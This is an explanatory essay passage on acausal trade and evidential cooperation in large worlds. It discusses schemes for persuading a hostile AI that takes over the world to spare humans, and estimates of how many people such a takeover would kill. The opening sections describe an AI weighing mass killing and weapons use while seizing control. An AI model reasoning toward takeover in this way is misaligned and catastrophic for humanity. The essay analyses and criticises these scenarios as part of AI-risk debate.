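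The AI might accept that it could be in a simulation but decide that only real effects matter, or it might reject the whole idea as fanciful, as most people do. Matolcsi doubted that an AI so resistant to abstract argument could take over the world, but he acknowledged that many shrewd politicians would never take a simulation argument seriously. There could also be so many other reasons to simulate Earth that the AI would have no idea what the simulators wanted.

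The discussion *Alignment by default* raises another difficulty. If the AI thinks it is very unlikely to be in a simulation, other small risks may outweigh that possibility. For instance, the humans it spares might build a second AI to fight it, or expanding more slowly might leave it exposed to aliens. These risks shrink if the AI can quickly take complete control of the solar system, so a more powerful AI might be more likely to spare people.

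Some writers have tried to influence the AI's beliefs directly. *Message to Any Future AI* is addressed to a superintelligence that may one day read it, and argues that the AI is probably in a simulation designed to test its benevolence, perhaps nested inside further simulations. Matolcsi said he published his own post in the hope that an AI would find it and take it as evidence that civilisations like ours make such promises.

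### Would humans keep their side?

Promises of this kind are hard to enforce. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, Wei Dai asked why anyone would feel bound by one after surviving. He compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the child ignores after growing up.

Matolcsi thought an adult with a large fortune might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one part in 100 million of it on action figures, and the scheme requires giving up no larger a fraction. Wei Dai answered that giving up so little is painless only because rich people run out of good uses for their money, and that future utilitarians who could turn every extra planet into more happiness would feel the full loss.

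The more an AI doubts the promise, the larger the reward must be, but the trade can still work. Suppose the promised reward is ten planets for each one spared, humans succeed as often as they fail, and half of those who succeed keep the promise. For every planet that hostile AIs give up, the simulated AIs then receive an average of five, so sparing people is still worthwhile. If humans succeed only once for every ten failures, the average falls to half a planet, and the reward would have to be more than twenty planets. The AI only needs to think it likely enough that somebody will provide the reward, and Matolcsi expected that a small group in a free society could do so.

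Soares doubted that people who had the resources to pay would want to. He guessed that one large universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, so they would do better to keep their resources together. Matolcsi found this strange coming from someone who warned parents that AI would kill their children. He argued that anyone who refused to promise a billionth of humanity's future resources, if that could greatly reduce the risk, should admit that the children were not their main concern. This criticism matters only if the trade would otherwise work, and Soares had several other reasons to think it would not.

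### Estimates of deaths after an AI takeover

An AI that accepted the bargain might still kill many people first. If nuclear or biological weapons gave it the best chance of taking over before a rival did, losing a few of its ten planets would hardly matter. Matolcsi therefore endorsed AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate that a takeover has a roughly 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thought his argument was a good case against the more extreme claim that an unaligned AI would be more than 80% likely to kill everyone.

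A commenter on Soares's essay guessed that, if humanity would not survive in some easier way, it had a 30% chance of substantially surviving through some kind of insurance trade. If the probability of extinction after a takeover were otherwise 80%, this would reduce it to 56%. Anyone who wanted to calculate the 30% rather than guess it would need to know the weight of the successful branches, the loss from delay and the strength of the rival offers.

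Soares saw no need to mention such possibilities every time he warned that AI would kill everyone. He compared doing so to telling people to wear seatbelts and adding that they might turn out to be immortal. If anything did save people, he thought it more likely that the AI would store scans of their brains and sell them to aliens it met in space. That would be an ordinary trade, since the AI and the aliens would be in contact, and the aliens might not be kind.

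The expectation that some people would survive has nevertheless become fairly common on LessWrong. Greenblatt's September 2025 notes on how many people an AI takeover would kill cite Matolcsi's scheme. Others expect survivors because an AI trained on human writing might care about humans a little. A critic of such views has warned that people who expect to survive a takeover may do less to prevent one.

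Two LessWrong posts from February 2026 link to Matolcsi's post and take up more practical questions. One is about whether reward-seeking AIs will respond to "distant incentives", and the other is about whether treating AIs well would make them less inclined to take over. One advantage of good treatment is that an AI can see it for itself while humans are still in charge. If AIs do respond to distant incentives, someone other than humanity's friends could promise them a larger reward for doing harm.

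## Cooperating with distant civilisations on the evidence of one's own choice

The bargains described so far depend on prediction. A hostile AI spares humans because it expects certain survivors to reward it, and the survivors do so because they have watched what it does. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires no such knowledge of a partner. Its supporters argue that in a huge universe, one's own choice is evidence of what similar distant agents choose. If so, one has a reason to promote those agents' values too.

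The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld made the first detailed case for this idea, which he called "multiverse-wide superrationality", in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). The paper's publisher, the Foundational Research Institute, was mainly concerned with preventing suffering in the far future and was succeeded by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR).

### Oesterheld's argument

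With its assumptions filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The universe is very large and contains a vast number of intelligent agents with whom we will never have contact.
2. Some of them make decisions in much the same way as we do, although they want different things.
3. If we decide to help other value systems whenever we can do so cheaply, this is evidence that those similar agents decide the same.
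4. We care about what happens where they live, and they care about what happens here.
5. Each side can often provide a lot of what the other wants while giving up little of what it wants itself.
6. We should therefore give weight to their values when we decide what to do here.

Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little remains. This person can either do 1 more unit of good by their own standard or create 100 units of value for distant agents who care about art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an art lover in a world full of interesting things, but also of war and misery, faces the opposite choice. If the two reason alike, each should expect to do better by being generous.

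The size of the universe matters because one's own choice is only weak evidence of what any one stranger will choose. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, twenty people choose once, without communicating. A cooperator adds $2 to everyone else's winnings, while a defector adds $5 to their own. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Suppose one player's decision to cooperate raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by *d*. Cooperating then brings in an extra $38 × *d* and costs $5, so it is worthwhile if *d* exceeds about 13%, which is a lot to expect of strangers. With a million players, *d* only has to exceed about 0.00025%.

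Oesterheld is willing to assume that 99.99% of distant agents have no correlation with us. If that leaves a billion who are correlated with us, and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. He denies that this is a Pascal's mugging, because the many small chances add up to a near-certainty. In the same way, someone who draws a million balls, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue, can count on about a thousand blue ones.

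This reply is sound if the chances are independent, but part of the doubt applies to all of them at once. If a person's choice is no evidence about any stranger, a larger universe doesn't help.

### Cooperation without modelling a partner

Acausal trade requires each agent to model the other. In ECL, the similarity between the agents links their choices, so neither has to examine the other or even know that it exists. Oesterheld considers ECL a special case of acausal trade that is much easier to carry out. He recommends ECL to humans now, whereas most writers discuss acausal trade only for superintelligent AIs.

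An agent also does not have to help the same agents that help it. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) gives an example with three agents that reason alike. Agent A can keep $1 or give B $4. B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. A cannot help C, the only agent that can help A. But both choose between keeping and giving, so if A gives, C probably gives too, in which case A gets $7 instead of $1.

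The example depends on how the agents describe their options. A chooses whether to clap its hands, and C chooses whether to stamp a wheel. They are making the same choice only if both think of it as keeping or giving. Chi and Aldred expect agents to face one abstract decision, whether to commit to being cooperative in general, and to work out the details afterwards.

Agents that never reason this way can still benefit from the generosity of others. PrudentBot would defect against these free riders, but in ECL their number doesn't affect whether cooperation is worthwhile, because their behaviour doesn't depend on ours. Helping a value system held only by free riders brings nothing in return, however, so Oesterheld would give weight only to the values of agents who reason this way themselves.

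ECL may be less simple than it seems. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Johannes Treutlein sees no sharp line between ECL and acausal trade. To know what my choice indicates about a similar agent, I have to work out what that agent would do in a situation somewhat like mine, while it tries to work out the same about me. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, thought supporters had paid too little attention to this problem. It was one of his reasons for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

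### An example with two value systems

Suppose a million civilisations want to relieve suffering and another million want to create art. Each has 10 units of resources and, as in Oesterheld's story, lives where its own goal is hard to advance further.

| | Relief produced per unit | Art produced per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation that wants relief | 1 | 5 |
| Civilisation that wants art | 5 | 1 |

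If every civilisation pursues its own goal, each produces 10 units of what it wants. If they all specialise in what they do best, each produces 50 units of what the others want, and both groups get five times as much.

If a civilisation that wants relief decides to specialise, its decision raises by *s* the probability that others with the same values specialise, and by *r* the probability that those that want art do. Each relief-seeking civilisation that specialises stops producing 10 units of relief, and each art-loving one that specialises starts producing 50. If *s* is 1% and *r* is 0.5%, specialising loses about 100,000 units of relief and gains 250,000. If *r* is only 0.1%, it still loses 100,000 but gains 50,000.

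The ratio of *r* to *s* is therefore what matters, and it has to be above one in five. If both were a thousand times smaller, the answer would be the same as long as the population was large enough. This makes small correlations less of a problem than they first seem, but it creates another difficulty, because the agents most like us probably share our values, and influencing them to be generous is a loss by those values.

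Chi and Aldred reach the same conclusion with a model of a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. Each agent can produce either $1 for its own values or $3 to be shared equally among all agents. Chi and Aldred assume that making a choice raises the probability of another agent making it by 0.002 if that agent shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't. Producing the $1 is then worth about $21 to your values, and sharing is worth about $30. With these payoffs, sharing is worse if your influence on agents with other values is less than about a third of your influence on agents who share yours. Chi thinks the real ratio is high enough, but the two authors take no joint position.

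Gains can also come from sources other than specialising. Someone who wants minds that enjoy friendship and someone who wants minds that enjoy athletic success could both create people who win team games with their closest friends. However, an environment also shapes the values of those who live in it, so distant civilisations may tend to be best at producing what they already want and have less reason to specialise in anything else.

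### Treutlein's model

In the example, everyone can see what to do, but real civilisations would have many different goals and would have to settle on the same terms without communicating. Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem under uncertainty. Each player lives in a separate universe and has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances. Players don't know each other's types, but they start with the same probabilities for those types and adjust them based on their own.

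For a player of type *t*, the expected total is

own production + (*n* − 1) × the sum, over all types *t′*, of *p*(*t′* given *t*) × *u*(*t′*, *t*)

where *n* is the number of players, *p*(*t′* given *t*) is the probability that another player is of type *t′*, and *u*(*t′*, *t*) is what a player of type *t′* produces for type *t*. If *n* is large, a player's own production hardly counts. A compromise is then good for a type if what it expects to gain from other types exceeds what it expects to lose because players of its own type compromise too. In the example of relief and art, suppose that all civilisations choose alike, and let *p* be the probability that another civilisation wants art. A relief-seeking civilisation gains 50 × *p* and loses 10 × (1 − *p*), so it should compromise if *p* is above one in six. Treutlein argues that doubts about whether other players reason similarly can go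 into the same probabilities.

The gains from cooperation shrink as players become less confident that other types exist. In one of Treutlein's cases, they fall roughly with the square of that probability, which is Armstrong's "double decrease". They fall more slowly if returns on resources diminish faster, because a little help is then worth more.

Treutlein also considers how to choose among compromises, using an example adapted from Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of a resource in one universe, and Bob has 5 in another. Each unit spent on Alice's goal, in either universe, is worth 1 to her. Spending *x* units on Bob's goal in one universe is worth √(2*x*) to him, so the first units spent there help him most. If each serves only their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.2. Both do better if they each spend the same amount on Bob's goal, provided it is between 1.25 and 2.5 units. At 1.25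 units each, Alice gets 12.5 but Bob still gets about 3.2, while at 2.5 units each, Bob gets about 4.5 but Alice still gets 10.

The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two gains. Here, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.8. Treutlein thinks that distant agents might converge on this solution because it follows from a few simple principles. Oesterheld had suggested putting everyone's values on a common scale and maximising a weighted sum. Treutlein proves that in every efficient compromise, all players maximise the same weighted sum, but objects that a scale chosen in advance could leave some players worse off than they would be without a compromise.

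Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's notion of a dependency equilibrium to show that such a compromise is consistent with evidential reasoning. In a dependency equilibrium, expectations about everyone's acts are linked, and each player's act has the best expected result when every act is judged on the assumption that the player performs it. Treutlein proves that any outcome better for everyone than ordinary selfish play is a dependency equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both dependency equilibria, so the theorem gives a player no reason to expect one over the other.

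The Nash solution also depends on what players would do without a deal, which is unclear in ECL because there are no negotiations that could break down. By default, players could each pursue their own goal. They could also choose whatever would strengthen their bargaining position, but this brings back the threats that writers on acausal trade hoped to exclude.

Smaller groups may also prefer to cooperate among themselves. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues its own goal. The first two share a secondary goal and could get 8 each by pursuing it together, which would leave the third with only 5. No outcome gives the first two 8 each and the third at least 15, so the pair has a reason to abandon any agreement that the third would prefer to selfish play. Treutlein proves that stable compromises exist under a different assumption about how outsiders respond,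 but it isn't clear how distant agents would all find the same one.

The model assumes evidential decision theory and a finite number of players who can commit themselves. It does not explain where correlations between agents come from. Most of its results also require that total value is the sum of the value in each universe, which excludes anyone who wants to raise average happiness across the universe. Treutlein's main purpose was to identify open problems, and he did not offer the model as a guide to action.

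### Whether other branches add anything

ECL does not depend on many-worlds. Chi and Aldred list three possibilities, any one of which would provide enough distant agents: space is infinite, our universe is one of many "bubbles" produced by eternal inflation (a popular theory of the early universe), or the branches of many-worlds exist.

Measurements show that space is very nearly flat, which fits both an infinite universe and a finite one whose curvature is too slight to detect. In 2011 the cosmologists Mihran Vardanyan, Roberto Trotta and Joseph Silk estimated with 99% probability that the whole universe is at least about 250 times as large as the part we can observe. A universe of that size might still contain no other civilisation if intelligent life is rare enough. Oesterheld answers that our choices matter more if there are many agents like us, so we should act mainly with that possibility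 in mind. Someone who cares about average welfare has reason to act mainly with a small universe in mind, because one civilisation can change the average more there.

If space is infinite and varied enough, many-worlds branches add few new kinds of partner, because distant regions already contain near-duplicates of Earth as well as agents with very different values. People in branches that split from ours recently are very similar to us, so our choices are strong evidence of theirs. But they want mostly the same things as we do, which leaves little to gain from cooperating. Branches that split off before humans evolved might contain more useful partners, who would be about as unfamiliar as aliens.

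Many-worlds matters more if space is finite and nearly empty. It also gives causal decision theorists a reason to cooperate. A person who commits now to cooperating causally affects all their future selves, including those in branches that have yet to split, and these selves can benefit from one another's cooperation. Oesterheld calls this a weaker version of his argument. It covers only agents created after the commitment, so it gives no reason to cooperate with existing aliens.

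### Shared norms and merged superintelligences

Andrew Critch agrees that distant agents can influence each other's choices, but thinks that supporters of acausal trade focus too much on deals between two parties. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he recommends asking what distant civilisations in general would value, because producing it could earn rewards from many of them at once. These civilisations could also agree on norms, including refusing some kinds of trade. Critch suggests that moral philosophy already comes close to this kind of inquiry.

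Critch's main candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries. Cells have membranes, people have skin, families have fences and states have borders, and others should get consent before crossing them. Likewise, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. He expects many kinds of beings to accept this norm because living things cannot exist without boundaries.

Critch uses a result called Payor's Lemma to argue that a norm can support itself without circular reasoning. The argument assumes that everyone adopts the norm if they can prove that a proof of the statement "everyone adopts the norm" would make it true.

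1. If the statement has a proof, then "if the statement has a proof, it is true" also has a proof, because it follows trivially.
2. By the supposition, everyone then adopts the norm. So if the statement has a proof, it is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 have just proved what the supposition requires, so everyone adopts the norm.

The proof applies equally to a bad norm, as long as everyone has the right disposition towards it. It shows that agents can agree without endlessly simulating each other, but it gives no reason to expect them to agree on boundaries in particular.

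Critch also believes that acausal trade involves no powerful information hazards that "stand up to clear and circumspect reasoning". People had told him the topic harmed the mental health of others they knew. He blames the way writers presented it, with too much emphasis on the worst possible trades. Critch has proved relevant theorems, but none of them rules out every harmful idea, so his view on the hazards is a considered opinion.

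He does not expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically, and says the norms do not solve the problem of keeping humanity safe. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* agreed, comparing humans to foolish explorers in a jungle whose inhabitants may have reached an understanding with each other. Another reader doubted that respect for boundaries would survive among very unequal parties, arguing that humans respect boundaries largely because crossing them provokes resistance.

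Scott Alexander took the idea of a universal agreement much further in "The Hour I First Believed", a half-joking essay of 1 April 2018. Two superintelligences with different goals might prefer merging to fighting, creating a successor that pursues both goals, weighted by the power each side had. If acausal trade works, superintelligences in separate universes could do the same without contact. Alexander adds the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematically possible universe exists. The superintelligences in all of them then act as a single "superentity" with one combined goal. In Alexander's account, the superentity also extends the bargain to weaker beings and looks after them in simulations, so that it closely resembles God.

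The combined goal in this story is the same kind of weighted sum that Treutlein's theorem requires. But the theorem describes what an efficient agreement would look like if the players reached one. Treutlein's three-player example suggests that they might split into rival groups instead, and Alexander does not explain in the story how to prevent this.

### Is one's choice really evidence about aliens?

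The correlation between agents' choices is the most disputed part of ECL. Some think it is so fragile that even a different mood could break it between two otherwise similar people. Others, including Oesterheld, think it is enough that both follow the same general theory of choice. He points out that evidential decision theory is compatible with any values, so agents who use it can want very different things. Chi and Aldred add that successful agents probably come to reason in similar ways because those ways work.

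Even so, not all similarity is useful. Suppose kind people in many places give to charity for the same reasons. Someone who gives because of ECL is reasoning differently from them, so their choice is evidence mainly about the few agents who have also considered the argument.

Some evidence suggests that people treat their own choices as evidence of what others will choose. Oesterheld cites experiments on the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which 97% of participants defected when told that the other player had defected, and 84% when told that the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they didn't know. A causal reasoner should defect in all three cases, while an evidential reasoner has a reason to cooperate only when the other player's choice is unknown. Psychologists usually attribute the result to irrationality, and Oesterheld himself doubts that most people have strong evidential intuitions.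 If so, people who take ECL seriously would be unusual, and their choices would be poor evidence of what everyone else will do.

Nobody can observe how distant aliens behave, so a person's own choice is one of the few available clues to their behaviour. This strengthens the argument in one respect.

Our own choice could be misleading evidence if some agents tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld thinks that such agents are rare. They also can't be too common, because if agent A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing.

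### Unknown values

Supporters can say little about what distant agents want. Oesterheld thinks evolution offers some clues, and agents who care about remote places probably have few purely local concerns. He also argues that this uncertainty doesn't justify ignoring other values, because we don't know how common our own are either. People on Earth hold many different values, and nothing suggests that any one person's are especially widespread.

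His practical advice therefore does not rely on guesses about aliens. He recommends promoting cooperation, moral reflection and a plurality of values, and discourages campaigns to spread one's own values at the expense of others, since similar agents would campaign for theirs. He considers AI especially important because a future superintelligence would be much better at discovering what distant agents want, and could stop trying to help them if it concluded that there were none. Building a guess about alien values into the AI would be riskier, because if ECL is mistaken, those values would displace human ones without any benefit.

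This advice is less radical than the argument behind it, and many people would accept most of it for ordinary reasons. The research field is small. CLR's *Overview* lists papers and posts on the subject but says that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities".

### Doubts about the decision theory

A causal decision theorist rejects ECL for the same reason they reject acausal trade. Experiments can't settle the dispute between causal and evidential theorists, because they disagree about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. If two identical players both cooperate, the evidential theorist says the result shows the benefit of cooperating, while the causal theorist says either player would have won more by defecting.

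Logical decision theories may not support ECL either, because it isn't clear that an alien with a different brain runs the same decision procedure as a human. Sylvester Kollin argues that functional decision theory recommends defecting even against some fairly realistic near-copies.

William MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that someone who has only a little confidence in evidential decision theory should still act on it. Suppose a generous act loses 10 units here but, under evidential decision theory, counts as gaining a million units elsewhere. With 1% confidence in the theory, the expected gain is 10,000 units. The argument assumes that gains under the two theories can be compared on one scale. It is also vulnerable in the same way as Pascal's mugging, since the less plausible theory determines the choice because the possible gains under it are larger.

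### Infinite totals

ECL is best suited to an infinite universe, but there we can't compare outcomes by simply adding up the gains. If infinitely many agents each gain $1, the total is infinite, and it is no larger if they each gain $2. Cooperating and defecting would then seem equally good. In the most extreme case, if every possible world exists, everything happens somewhere whatever we do. Oesterheld notes that no action then seems better than any other.

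A natural reply is to compare averages over larger and larger regions of space. In the example of relief and art, this gives the same answer as before if the two kinds of civilisation are mixed in stable proportions. If the proportions keep changing as the region grows, or depend on where one starts, the method may give no answer. Philosophers have proposed other ways to rank infinite outcomes, but all have serious problems.

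Supporters say that an infinite universe causes problems for ordinary ethics too. They are partly right, but someone who counts only the effects they cause can usually compare two finite differences, whereas ECL links each choice to infinitely many others. Oesterheld and Treutlein both expect their conclusions to hold under a good theory of infinite value. Treutlein is more worried that value systems may vary continuously, which his model cannot represent because it has a finite list of types.

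### How language models answer such questions

Humans rarely face choices involving near-copies of themselves, but companies run many copies of the same language model at once. In 2024 Oesterheld, Emery Cooper, Miles Kodama, Linh Chi Nguyen and Ethan Perez published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems to study how models reason about them. Some questions test ability, for example by asking what evidential decision theory recommends in a given case, and have answers that all decision theorists accept. Others test attitudes by asking what one should do where the theorists disagree.

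They tested the questions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and other developers. Attitudes differed widely between models, but each model was fairly consistent across question types. Models that scored higher on ability tended to favour evidential decision theory. That may be because they learned from more of the online writing in which one-boxing is popular, so the trend doesn't show that the theory is correct.

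Those models are now old, and a stated attitude is different from a choice in a game. Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, did not cooperate reliably in the 2026 experiments on similar partners. Similarity evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will treat its choice as evidence of its partner's. To cooperate with aliens, a model would have to treat its choice as evidence of what agents with different designs and goals will choose, which is a much harder test than a game between copies.
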